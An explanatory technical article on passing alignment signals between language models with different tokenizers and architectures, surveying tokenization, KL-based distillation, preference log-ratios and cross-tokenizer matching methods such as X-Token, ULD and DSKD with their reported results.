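# Transferring alignment signals between models with different tokenizers and architectures

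## Tokenizers, architectures and the kinds of signal two models can share

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then tune it on far less data to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers or users intend. An alignment signal is anything taken from an aligned model that can push another model towards the same behaviour, such as example answers, a judgement about which of two answers is better, or a set of probabilities over words.

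Alignment signals are easiest to pass between two models when one laboratory built both to the same design. Models from different laboratories usually have different tokenizers, which split text into different pieces, and they often differ in architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of their internal layers. Much of the practical interest is in using a trusted model, usually a small and well-tested one, to steer or supervise a larger and more capable model from another developer. How well this can work depends first on what each kind of signal consists of.

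### Tokens and vocabularies

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A tokenizer splits text into these tokens. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes a tokenizer as a vocabulary, which fixes the set of possible tokens, and a function that maps any text to a sequence of them. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and the network works only with these numbers.

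Many vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to help translation systems handle rare words. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols in a training text into a new symbol, and repeats this for a chosen number of merges. The final vocabulary holds the starting characters plus one symbol per merge. In the paper's toy example, the training words are *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The first four merges join *r* to the end-of-word mark, *l* to *o*, *lo* to *w*, and *e* to the *r* that ends a word. The word *lower*, which is not in the training text, then becomes two tokens, *low* and a word-final *er*.

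A tokenizer trained on different text learns different merges. The sample code in the same paper uses different words and counts (*low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times, *widest* three times), and ten merges on those counts split *lower* into four tokens: *low*, *e*, *r* and the end mark. The word appears in this text, but too rarely for *e* and *r* to merge within ten steps. Sennrich and colleagues had this problem within a single translation system. When the two languages' encodings were learned separately, the same name could be split differently in each, which made it harder for the network to map one to the other. They could learn one encoding on both languages together, but laboratories that release models independently have no joint encoding.

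Tokenizers that start from bytes, the 256 values computers use to store text, can encode any string, and any two of them share those 256 starting symbols. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, write a byte-pair vocabulary as an ordered list that starts with the alphabet, followed by merged tokens that each join two earlier entries. The tokenizer encodes new text by applying the merges in that order. One side effect is tokenization bias, in which a token boundary reveals something about the text that follows it. For example, the tokenizer of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has *122* as a single token, so the model never continues the token *12* with *2*.

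### Next-token probabilities and distillation

Given the tokens so far, a language model computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If s(t) is the logit of token t, then

p(t) = exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(u)), summing over every token u in the vocabulary.

To generate text, the computer draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, so its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities.

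Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs or probabilities. When the two have the same vocabulary, the usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P(t) for the teacher's probability of token t and Q(t) for the student's. There are two versions:

forward KL = Σ P(t) · log (P(t) / Q(t))

reverse KL = Σ Q(t) · log (Q(t) / P(t))

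Training sums either the forward or the reverse KL divergence over the positions in a text. Both are zero when the teacher's and student's distributions are identical, but they penalize different errors. According to *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), forward KL penalizes a student for giving no probability where the teacher gives some, and reverse KL penalizes it for giving probability where the teacher gives none.

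An invented example shows why the choice between forward and reverse KL matters for alignment. Suppose a well-behaved teacher begins its reply to a dangerous request with *Sorry* 49.5% of the time, *I* 49.5% of the time and *Sure* 1% of the time. The student can only put either 98% on *Sorry* and 1% on each of the others, or a third on each. Forward KL is 1.59 for the concentrated student and 0.36 for the even one, while reverse KL is 0.63 for the concentrated student and 0.91 for the even one. Training on forward KL would therefore favour the student that starts to comply one time in three.

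The choice between forward and reverse KL matters less as the student gets closer to the teacher. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show that the two give the same training updates, to a first approximation, when the student nearly matches the teacher, but different updates otherwise. A student at an optimum of forward KL spreads its predictions more widely than the teacher does on average, and its entropy, the standard measure of that spread, exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. Reverse KL usually narrows the predictions, although in their toy model it widened them once the teacher became too hard to imitate. They treat the choice of text as a separate decision, since the models can be compared on the teacher's answers or on the student's own, which is on-policy distillation.

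Whether forward or reverse KL works better depends on the measure used. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with 546 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) learned from a teacher with 1.82 billion. The student's cross-entropy was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, where lower is better. Cross-entropy measures how much probability a model gives to real text, so it penalizes the same omissions that forward KL does. The result is therefore only weak evidence about which version would better transfer refusals.

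### Preferences, rewards and the log-ratio

Much of what makes a model well behaved comes from comparisons. People, or another model, see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any answer a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: a language model with one extra layer that outputs the number, trained under the Bradley–Terry model of choice. In that model,

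probability that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

Developers then tune the language model to earn high reward without straying far from its starting point. They maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the tuned model from the untuned one, computed over whole answers, with β setting the price of straying. The optimal solution has a simple form. For a given prompt and any answer y,

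tuned(y) = untuned(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where tuned(y) and untuned(y) are the two models' probabilities for the answer, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log (tuned(y) / untuned(y)) + β · log Z.

Z depends only on the prompt, so the last term cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term, the log-ratio between the tuned model and its untuned version, ranks the answers exactly as the reward did. This cancellation makes the formula usable, because computing Z would require summing over every possible answer.

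That derivation assumes a model tuned to the optimum against a known reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) extend it to every tuned model, regardless of how it was tuned, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. For any tuned model and its untuned version, the log-ratio is a reward for which the tuned model would be the optimal solution. They call this log-ratio the "behavior delta".

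The extension is an identity, so it also holds for a badly tuned model. If an answer is ten times as likely under the tuned model as under the untuned one, its implied reward at β = 1 is log 10, about 2.3, whether tuning favoured the answer for its honesty or for its bullet points. The log-ratio reflects every change that tuning made, without separating out the ones the developers wanted. Conveniently for transfer, tuning normally leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so the two models in the ratio tokenize text identically, and tokenizer differences become a problem only when a third model is involved.

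### Four channels and the access they need

An alignment signal can pass between models as text, as a score for a whole text, as token probabilities, or as activations, which are the numbers a network's layers compute while producing an output. Transfer is text-level when it uses text or whole-text scores and logit-level when it uses token probabilities.

| Channel | What passes | Access to the source model | What a mismatch disturbs |
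|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Answers, critiques, labels | A text-only interface | Special tokens, chat templates |
| Whole-text scores | One number or verdict per answer | An interface that returns the score; for a log-ratio, usually open weights | Chat templates, averages per token |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities over next tokens | Top-k probabilities for part of the signal, open weights for all of it | Token positions, possible outcomes, special tokens |
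| Activations | Vectors from inside the network | Open weights | Number and width of layers, token positions |

Text has the fewest requirements of any signal two models can share. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes white-box distillation methods, which use the teacher's token probabilities or internal states, from black-box methods, which use only the text it writes. For proprietary models, black-box methods are often the only option. The standard black-box method, as *SODA* (2026) describes it, is to collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and fine-tune the student to make those answers more probable.

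If a model has open weights, meaning its parameters are published, anyone with enough hardware can compute the full probability distribution over tokens. Commercial interfaces give at most the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* limits k to 20 and notes that support varies by model. OpenAI's most capable models return no log probabilities. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless reasoning effort is set to "none", and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. Anthropic offers an interface to its Claude models that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but it always returns the log probability field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google has been more open with its Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives.

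A truncated list also changes what the student learns. Zucchet and Linderman found in their toy model that keeping only the top k tokens could shift the student's entropy. The effect depended on whether the teacher or the student picked the tokens, and on whether training discarded the leftover probability or kept it as one extra category.

Whole-text scores are easy to get from a reward model, since its owner can return one number through any interface. A log-ratio between a tuned and an untuned model is harder to get because it requires the probability of an answer supplied by someone else, and OpenAI's interface reports probabilities only for tokens the model has just produced. In practice one has to run both models, which usually means having their weights.

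### Where two models fail to fit

Token probabilities are hard to compare across tokenizers. The two tokenizers that split *lower* differently have *er* and *e* in the second position, so a position-by-position comparison would match different pieces of text. The vocabularies also differ. Token number 4,000 may be a comma in one and a piece of a German word in the other, so the sums in the KL formulas have no common set of tokens t to run over. Phan and colleagues state that any ratio of token probabilities requires both models to assign probability over the same set of events.

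There are two partial remedies. One is to use only the shared vocabulary, the tokens whose text is identical in both models. The other is to compare matched spans, stretches of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both tokenizations. *Lower* has two such spans, *low* and *er*, and each model can compute a probability for each. But as *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* points out, infinitely many byte sequences could replace a span, so the full distribution over alternatives cannot be computed. Ordinary distillation gets that distribution for each token in one run of the model.

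Special tokens cause a separate problem because they do not represent ordinary text. One typically marks the end of an answer, and others mark where the user's turn stops and the model's begins. The fixed arrangement of these markers is called a chat template, and each laboratory chooses its own. When the teacher's signal is text, its markers can simply be removed and the words wrapped in the student's template, though this step is easy to forget. Transferring token probabilities also requires matching the markers in one vocabulary to those in the other, and a mistake there affects where the student stops writing.

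Models with different tokenizers and architectures can mostly share scores for whole texts, because a reward model processes the text with its own tokenizer and returns a number. The exception is a score averaged per token, which changes when a different tokenizer splits the same answer into more tokens.

Activations are the hardest signal to share between models with different architectures. A layer of width 4,096 produces a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position, which can't be compared directly with the vector from a layer of width 2,560. If one network has 32 layers and the other 48, researchers must also decide which layers correspond. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* includes an optional step that pairs layers (the last with the last, for example), compares activations at the ends of matched spans, and learns a projection from the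 student's width to the teacher's. The step was particularly useful in some cases where teacher and student had the same underlying architecture, which makes their activations easier to match. Steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, are hard to transfer for the same reasons.

Text, scores and token probabilities do not raise this difficulty, because they are outputs. The KL formulas contain probabilities and no layers, and a reward model needs only the finished answer. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) steers a large model with the logits of small ones. Because the method uses only outputs, the models can come from different families, though they must share a vocabulary. Architecture can still limit the result, since a student too small to represent the teacher's distribution will not match it even if the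 signal is clean.

### How large each signal is

The table is based on a hypothetical answer of 500 tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000, and a second tokenizer that shares enough boundaries with the first to give 450 matched spans. Each probability takes up 32 bits, a common storage size.

| Signal | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One preference label | 1 | 1 bit |
| The text itself | 500 tokens | at most about 8,500 bits |
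| Likelihoods of matched spans | 450 numbers | 14,400 bits |
| Top-20 probabilities | 10,000 numbers | 320,000 bits |
| Full token probabilities | 64 million numbers | about 2 billion bits |

Going from the full distribution to matched spans leaves about 142,000 times fewer numbers, but the useful signal shrinks by much less. Nearly all of the 64 million probabilities belong to tokens that neither model would ever write at that point. Many of the rest concern spelling and grammar, which any pretrained student has already learned. The 32-bit format also stores each probability with more precision than the student can use.

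There is some evidence that the interesting differences between models cluster at few positions. When Mitchell and colleagues combined a small tuned model with a large untuned one, the combination changed the small model's predictions at only a sparse set of steps. A preference label may bear on exactly what a developer wants to transfer, such as whether an answer was safe, but it is a single, often noisy bit about a whole pair of answers, and it does not show which sentence made the difference. Developers have to train the receiving model and observe its behavior to learn how these considerations balance, because counting the numbers in each signal cannot settle it.

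### Two directions of transfer

Most distillation runs from a strong teacher to a weak student, such as from a 1.82-billion-parameter model to a 546-million-parameter one. The aim is a model that costs less to run, and copying everything the teacher does makes sense because the teacher is better at nearly everything.

When a small trusted model teaches a large one, the teacher behaves better than the student but has less knowledge and skill. A KL loss reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so fully minimizing it would turn the large model into a copy of the small one that costs more to run. One response is to transfer less information. In weak-to-strong training, the small model supplies only labels, in the hope that the large one will learn their intent without their errors.

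The other response is to pass on just the difference that tuning made. Mitchell and colleagues multiply the large untuned model's probability for each next token by the small models' ratio:

combined(t) ∝ large untuned(t) · small tuned(t) / small untuned(t)

Applying a small model's tuning to a large untuned model is called up-scaling, and applying a large model's tuning to a small untuned model is called down-scaling. Down-scaling has little practical use, since anyone who can do it already has the large tuned model, but running both shows what each stage of training contributes. With GPT-4 as the judge, a larger pretrained model mainly improved factual accuracy, and tuning at larger scale mainly improved helpfulness. Up-scaling therefore keeps the large model's knowledge, but the results suggest that a small model's tuning is a poorer signal for behaviour than a large model's. The experiments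 also stayed within one model family at a time (Llama, Llama 2 or Falcon), so they did not test the multiplication across different vocabularies, where it would not work directly because it needs the same list of tokens on both sides.

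## Matching two tokenizations of the same text

Comparing token probabilities across tokenizers requires matching both positions in the text and entries in the two vocabularies. Matching positions is nearly mechanical because both tokenizations spell out the same text, but matching vocabulary entries takes some guesswork. Both steps need only the two tokenizers.

### Finding the shared boundaries

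The usual procedure keeps one pointer in each token sequence and compares where the two current tokens end, measured as offsets from the start of the text.

1. If the offsets are equal, both tokenizations have a boundary there. Close a group containing every token on either side since the last shared boundary, and advance both pointers.
2. If the offsets differ, advance the pointer whose token ends earlier.
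3. Repeat until the text runs out.

Each step moves at least one pointer, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The end of the text is always a shared boundary, so every token belongs to a group.

Suppose the student splits *unhappiness* into *un* and *happiness*, which end at offsets 2 and 11, and the teacher splits it into *unh*, *app* and *iness*, which end at 3, 6 and 11. The student's 2 is behind the teacher's 3, so the student's pointer moves to 11. The teacher's pointer then moves to 6 and then to 11. This is the only boundary they share, so the word forms a single group of two student tokens and three teacher tokens. *CSD* (2026), which describes a method for distilling across tokenizers, records this shape as 2:3. If both tokenizers treat the rest of the sentence *Her unhappiness grew.* alike, *Her*, *grew* and the full stop each form a 1:1 group.

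### One-to-one pairs and longer spans

Strict matching keeps the 1:1 groups and ignores the rest. In the example, the student would get a signal on three of its five tokens. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses strict matching to distil a mathematical reasoning model into students from other model families. It drops partial overlaps because there is no unique way to divide one teacher token's log probability among several student tokens, or to merge several teacher tokens' log probabilities into one. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the same distinction between strict groups and "mismatch groups".

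The argument is stronger for dividing than for merging, since merging only requires multiplying the token probabilities within a span. Suppose the student gives *un* 2% and then *happiness* 30%, or 0.6% for the whole word. The teacher gives *unh* 1%, *app* 90% and *iness* 95%, or about 0.86%. The comparison shows that the teacher gives the word a slightly higher probability, but not which of the student's two tokens is responsible for the difference. Because of tokenization bias, the two products can also describe different events. For example, a teacher that tokenizes digits one at a time can follow *1* and *2* with any digit, but Llama 3 cannot follow *12* with another digit.

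Strict matching probably doesn't skip words at random. Tokenizers tend to agree on short, common words and disagree on longer, rarer ones, so in the example the strict method skips the one word that carries much meaning. In practice, He and colleagues found less of a problem. A high share of their students' tokens matched from the start of training, as did most of the informative tokens in an answer they plotted. *ACTD* (2026) is less strict and pairs the nearest boundaries in order, which covers more of the text but can give a student token a signal about slightly different characters.

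A single extra marker can make some versions of the boundary search fail. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, includes a version that decodes both sequences piece by piece and closes a group whenever the two accumulated strings match. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) shows how it fails on *Hello world.* Llama 3's tokenizer puts a start-of-text marker first by default, but those of Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini do not. The accumulated strings therefore never match, and the whole text ends up in one useless group.

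Their alternative scores every possible alignment of the two sequences and picks the best. A pair of equal tokens adds 3 points, an unequal pair subtracts 3, a token that equals a run of k tokens on the other side adds 1.5 times k, and leaving out a token subtracts 1.5. On *Hello world.* the best alignment leaves out the start marker and pairs everything else correctly. Scoring a sample of 2,000 tokens takes about 134 milliseconds, and CPUs can do it while the GPUs train the model. But the scores only cover runs where one side is a single token, so the five tokens of *unhappiness* total −7.5 whether they are all left out or some are paired wrongly. Matching only the text of the answer, without its markers, is a simpler fix for the start-marker problem.

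### Exact matches between vocabularies

The simplest way to pair vocabularies is to match tokens with identical text. NVIDIA's *Cross-Tokenizer (X-Token) Off-Policy Distillation*, a guide to its training software, gives the overlap between the tokenizers of six open models as the percentage of the smaller vocabulary's tokens that are shared.

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 SuperBPE | gpt-oss |
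|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron | 51 | 55 | 74 | 42 | 76 |
| Qwen3 | | 85 | 63 | 41 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 | | | 67 | 50 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 | | | | 49 | 65 |
| OLMo 2 SuperBPE | | | | | 37 |

SuperBPE allows a token to span several words, which probably explains the low figures for that version of OLMo 2.

Dividing by the smaller vocabulary gives the highest possible overlap percentage. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) instead reports the overlap as a share of each model's vocabulary. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two generations from one developer, share 131,612 tokens, which is 87% of Qwen3's vocabulary but only 53% of Qwen3.5's, so when Qwen3.5 is the teacher, nearly half of its vocabulary has no exact counterpart in the student. Across all the pairs in the paper, shared tokens made up 53% to 94% of the teacher's vocabulary.

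These counts also give a rare token the same weight as a comma. Frequent tokens are more likely to match, so the overlap in running text is usually higher than in the table. But a high overlap can hide the loss of an entire category of tokens, as it did with numbers in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, the closest pair in the table.

### Matching by spelling

*Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) pairs the leftover tokens by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Its rule, MinED, maps each token to the nearest string in the other vocabulary, so *gets* maps to *get* and *immediately* to *immediate*. An earlier method required exact matches. Where the two tokens at a position differed, it discarded the teacher's distribution and kept only the token that appeared in the text.

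They tested the rule by training Llama 2 7B on predictions from itself and two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Replacing exact matching with MinED raised the average score from 41.57 to 41.75 on reasoning tasks, from 15.49 to 15.56 on programming and from 64.24 to 64.56 on common sense. Llama 2 scored 40.44 on the reasoning tasks after training on the same texts without the other models' predictions, so most of the improvement there was already present with exact matching.

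However, spelling is a poor guide to meaning. *Illegal* is two edits away from *legal*, as far as *immediately* is from *immediate*. Tokens with exact counterparts avoid this problem, but for a token without one, matching by spelling could assign its probability to a token with the opposite meaning. Such an error would barely affect a benchmark average, but it could matter a good deal when a model is learning what to refuse.

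Later methods use more than the token strings. *FuseChat* (2024) counts how often each token of one model lines up with each token of the other in real text. This worked better than exact matching and edit distance for fusing two chat models, OpenChat and InternLM. *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) criticizes edit distance for comparing only surface strings, and also uses the models' logits to score each pairing. *ACTD* takes each teacher token that is missing from the student's vocabulary, splits it with the student's tokenizer, and maps it to the first piece. Mapping the teacher's probabilities to the student's tokens and back changed them, so the mapping itself added noise.

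### X-Token's projection matrix

Sreenivas and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, replace one-to-one pairs with a matrix of weights, in which each row is a student token and each column a teacher token. Simple string rules fill it:

- A student token whose text exactly matches a teacher token gets a weight of 1 for that token.
- For any other student token, the teacher's tokenizer splits the text into pieces. The pieces get weights of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, in order. The program keeps the four largest and rescales them to add up to 1.

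*Hundreds* becomes *Hund* with weight 0.909 and *reds* with 0.091, and *201* becomes *2*, *0* and *1* with weights of about 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. If W(s, t) is the weight from student token s to teacher token t, the student's distribution over the teacher's vocabulary is

projected(t) = Σ W(s, t) · student(s), summing over every student token s.

A student that puts 60% on *201* thus contributes 54% to *2*, about 5% to *0* and 0.5% to *1*. The weight on *2* is right, since a teacher about to generate the same number would start with that digit. The weight on *0* is strictly speaking an error, because the number doesn't start with 0. Consistent with this, the average score with a fixed matrix was 35.9 when each piece got a tenth of the weight of the one before, 34.3 when it got half and 34.1 when all pieces weighed the same. No test put all the weight on the first piece, so it is unclear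 whether the later pieces help at all.

The matrix takes about a minute to build and less than 5 megabytes to store. Only 443 of Llama's 128,256 tokens split into more than four pieces under Qwen's tokenizer. Letting training adjust the weights raised the average score from 38.4 to 38.9 in a longer run. NVIDIA also recommends printing a sample of the mappings and checking by eye that numbers, punctuation and special tokens are mapped sensibly.

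### Numbers that fail to match

The matrix is meant to fix two failures in GOLD, a method from Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025). GOLD compares the probabilities of shared tokens directly. It sorts each model's remaining tokens by probability and compares them by rank, regardless of their text.

One failure is over-strict matching, where useful pairs such as *Hundreds* and *Hund* count as unshared because their strings differ. The more damaging one is the suppression of uncommon tokens. Ranking may compare *201* with an unrelated teacher token, such as a punctuation mark. At the same time, training on the shared tokens pushes *201* down, because all tokens compete for the same total probability. Sreenivas and colleagues show that the gradient of the shared-token loss with respect to an unshared token's logit is

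student(j) · M

where student(j) is the student's probability for that token and M is the teacher's total probability on shared tokens. This is never negative, and training moves logits against the gradient, so this part of the loss can only lower the token's logit, even when the token is the correct answer.

To catch the problem in advance, they sort the student's vocabulary into categories and count how many tokens in each have an exact counterpart in the teacher's. With Phi-4-mini as the teacher, every number in Llama's vocabulary has a counterpart. With Qwen3, which splits numbers into single digits, all 88 punctuation tokens and all 13 single-digit tokens match, but none of the 1,100 two- and three-digit numbers do. Those numbers make up less than 1% of Llama's vocabulary, so the overall overlap does not reveal the problem.

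X-Token has two versions, and the audit results determine which one to use. If a category that matters for the task is missing, P-KL is used. It drops the split between shared and unshared tokens and applies the matrix to the student's whole distribution. Otherwise, H-KL is used. It keeps GOLD's split and adds the matrix's best matches to the shared list, which adds 622 pairs for Phi-4-mini and Llama.

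The table gives results for four pairs of models after 5,000 training steps. The average covers five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Teacher and student | Numbers match? | GOLD: average / GSM8K | X-Token: average / GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 1B | No | 34.54 / 1.97 | 36.77 / 10.46 (P-KL) |
| Qwen3 4B, OLMo 2 1B | No | 36.77 / 4.09 | 43.00 / 32.83 (P-KL) |
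| Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 37.66 / 12.81 | 37.70 / 12.89 (H-KL) |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 1B | Yes | 33.01 / 6.22 | 33.13 / 6.52 (H-KL) |

X-Token had the highest average of the methods tested in each setting, but it beat GOLD by a wide margin only where numbers failed to match. Even there, it led the best rival by about 0.6 points. Where numbers did match, it barely beat GOLD, although the gain grew to 0.5 points with Phi-4-mini in a longer run. Picking the wrong version had a larger effect, losing 3.6 points with Qwen3 and 1.7 with Phi-4-mini. Bad matching can also be worse than having no teacher. In the longer run with Qwen3, Llama scored 2.6% on GSM8K with GOLD, 10.3% with plain training on the same texts, and 15.5% with P-KL.

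These students were all small pretrained models, and none of the benchmarks measured behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. Sreenivas and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the critical categories by hand, and that they validated the audit mainly on numbers. For transferring refusals, the obvious categories to choose would be the words that open a refusal and the markers that end a turn.

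### Spaces, bytes and special tokens

Many apparent mismatches are only differences in notation. Llama 3's tokenizer stores a leading space as *Ġ*, and tokenizers built with Google's SentencePiece library store it as *▁*, so a raw comparison would treat *Ġthe* and *▁the* as different tokens. X-Token converts both symbols to an ordinary space before comparing, and likewise standardizes the various symbols for a new line. Deleting the symbols instead would conflate *the* with a leading space and *the* without one, which are separate tokens with separate probabilities.

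Rare characters cause a similar problem because some tokenizers split them into single-byte tokens written as hexadecimal codes. X-Token replaces each code with the byte itself. An emoji usually takes four or more bytes, so a token boundary can fall inside one. Offsets counted in bytes can represent that boundary, unlike offsets counted in characters. *CSD* counts in characters but also checks that the decoded text of each pair agrees.

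When tokenizers group digits differently, positions are easier to match than vocabularies. Llama 3 splits *2026* into *202* and *6*, while Qwen3 splits it into four digits. The boundary search finds a 1:3 group for *202* and a 1:1 match for *6*. A problem arises only when the student's probability for *202* has to be matched to a counterpart in Qwen3's vocabulary.

Special tokens need their own matching rule. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* leaves them out of the shared vocabulary, so comparing the models over that vocabulary can't teach the student when to stop. X-Token pairs special tokens whose roles are unambiguous, such as the two models' end-of-turn tokens. But even a correct pairing can transfer unwanted behavior. In He and colleagues' experiments, the teacher reasoned at great length, and its signal discouraged students from ending their reasoning or their answers,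 so many answers reached the length limit. Removing the end markers from the training signal helped but did not solve the problem by itself.

Before matching starts, each model should receive the conversation in its own chat template. He and colleagues format the conversation in the student's template to generate an answer, then rebuild it in the teacher's template and append the answer text for scoring. If they gave the teacher the student's formatted prompt instead, its tokenizer might split the unfamiliar markers into ordinary text, and the teacher would score the answer in a context unlike any it was tuned on. The boundary search would not reveal this mistake, because the answer's tokens would still match.

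## Distilling token probabilities on a fixed set of texts

After matching positions and vocabularies, developers need a loss, a formula that measures the remaining difference between teacher and student so that training can reduce it. The simplest setting uses texts chosen in advance, such as existing documents or answers the teacher wrote earlier. Both models read the same text, the loss compares the probabilities they give at each point, and training changes only the student. Losses differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they keep and in how they match the teacher's probabilities to the student's.

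### Comparing probabilities by rank

Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, avoid matching vocabularies altogether. Their loss, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), starts from the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of moving probability around until one distribution becomes the other. Computing it requires a price for moving probability between each pair of tokens. Since nothing relates the two vocabularies, they charge the same price for every move. They also pad the smaller vocabulary with entries of zero probability. The loss then sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the differences:

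sorted distance = Σ |student's i-th largest probability − teacher's i-th largest probability|

Sorting is fast, whereas the running time of the general calculation grows faster than the cube of the vocabulary size. But sorting discards which token each probability belongs to. Suppose the teacher gives *yes* a probability of 0.9 and *no* 0.1, and the student gives the reverse. Both sorted lists are 0.9, 0.1, so the distance is zero, while the forward KL divergence is 1.76. If the tokens were *Sorry* and *Sure* instead, a student that usually complies with a dangerous request would be at zero distance from a teacher that usually refuses.

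The sorted distance therefore cannot be used alone. Boizard and colleagues multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the cross-entropy for predicting the next token. Cross-entropy favours the right token, and the sorted distance adjusts the student's confidence in it. If the text says *yes*, cross-entropy alone would push the student towards certainty, but the combined loss is lowest at the teacher's probability of 0.9.

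Even with the combined loss, training can get stuck. If the student in the same two-token example starts at 0.1 on *yes*, it has to pass through an even split to reach 0.9, and an even split is far from the teacher's sorted list. When the student reaches one third, the sorted distance pushes the probability of *yes* down as hard as cross-entropy pushes it up. Training stops there with a loss of 1.80, although the loss at 0.9 is only 0.11. Real training involves many tokens and a lot of noise, which may carry the student past such a point, but the sorted term can still work against a correction.

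ULD also pairs positions by index, so the student's fiftieth token is matched with the teacher's fiftieth. After the first word that the tokenizers split into different numbers of tokens, the loss compares predictions about different places in the text.

Despite these flaws, ULD did well in its first tests. Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct wrote answers for five question-answering and summarization datasets, and three students with 350 to 560 million parameters learned from them. Averaged over the six teacher-student pairs, adding the sorted distance raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, from 72.03 to 74.33, and the score for dialogue summaries from 26.09 to 27.14. In one pair it lowered two of the five scores slightly. In tasks like these, the text usually makes the correct answer clear, so cross-entropy can make up for the missing token identities. *Bridging the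 Tokenizer Gap* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing losses for neglecting what tokens mean, and instead re-encodes the teacher's predictions in the student's vocabulary.

### Sharing a prediction head

The last step of a language model multiplies the final layer's activations by a matrix, the prediction head, which yields one logit per vocabulary entry. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, make two models comparable by running both through the same head. Their method, DSKD, does this once in each direction:

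1. A learned linear map converts the teacher's final activations to the student's width.
2. The student's head turns them into probabilities over the student's vocabulary. Training adjusts the map so that these probabilities predict the actual next tokens.
3. One loss pulls the student's own predictions towards these converted teacher predictions.
4. A second map converts the student's activations to the teacher's width, the teacher's head turns them into probabilities, and a KL loss compares these with the teacher's own predictions.

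The motivation came partly from a simulation with two-dimensional activations. The KL divergence between teacher and student stalled well above zero with separate heads and came closer to zero with a shared head.

DSKD matches positions using attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh other tokens in a text. For each student token, it scores the similarity of every teacher token and uses those scores to take a weighted average of the teacher's activations. The method therefore needs no boundary search, but it requires a teacher with open weights because it uses the teacher's activations and head.

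In step 3, the student learns from a converted version of the teacher, and the conversion can be wrong. When the vocabularies differ, Zhang and colleagues skip this loss wherever the converted teacher fails to predict the token in the text. This rule makes sense for factual errors but could be a problem for behaviour. If the text complies with a dangerous request that the teacher would have refused, the refusal counts as a wrong prediction, and only the loss in step 4 can still pass it on to the student.

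Zhang and colleagues distilled Qwen1.5 1.8B into the smallest GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, and scored its answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. DSKD averaged 18.02, against 17.46 for Wan and colleagues' MinED, 17.11 for ULD and 16.62 for fine-tuning on text alone. Tsiapali, Do and Knill reran the comparison in *Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation with Key-Query Matching for Large Language Models* (2026) and found a larger lead, with 18.49 for DSKD, 15.86 for MinED, 15.64 for ULD and 15.32 for text alone.

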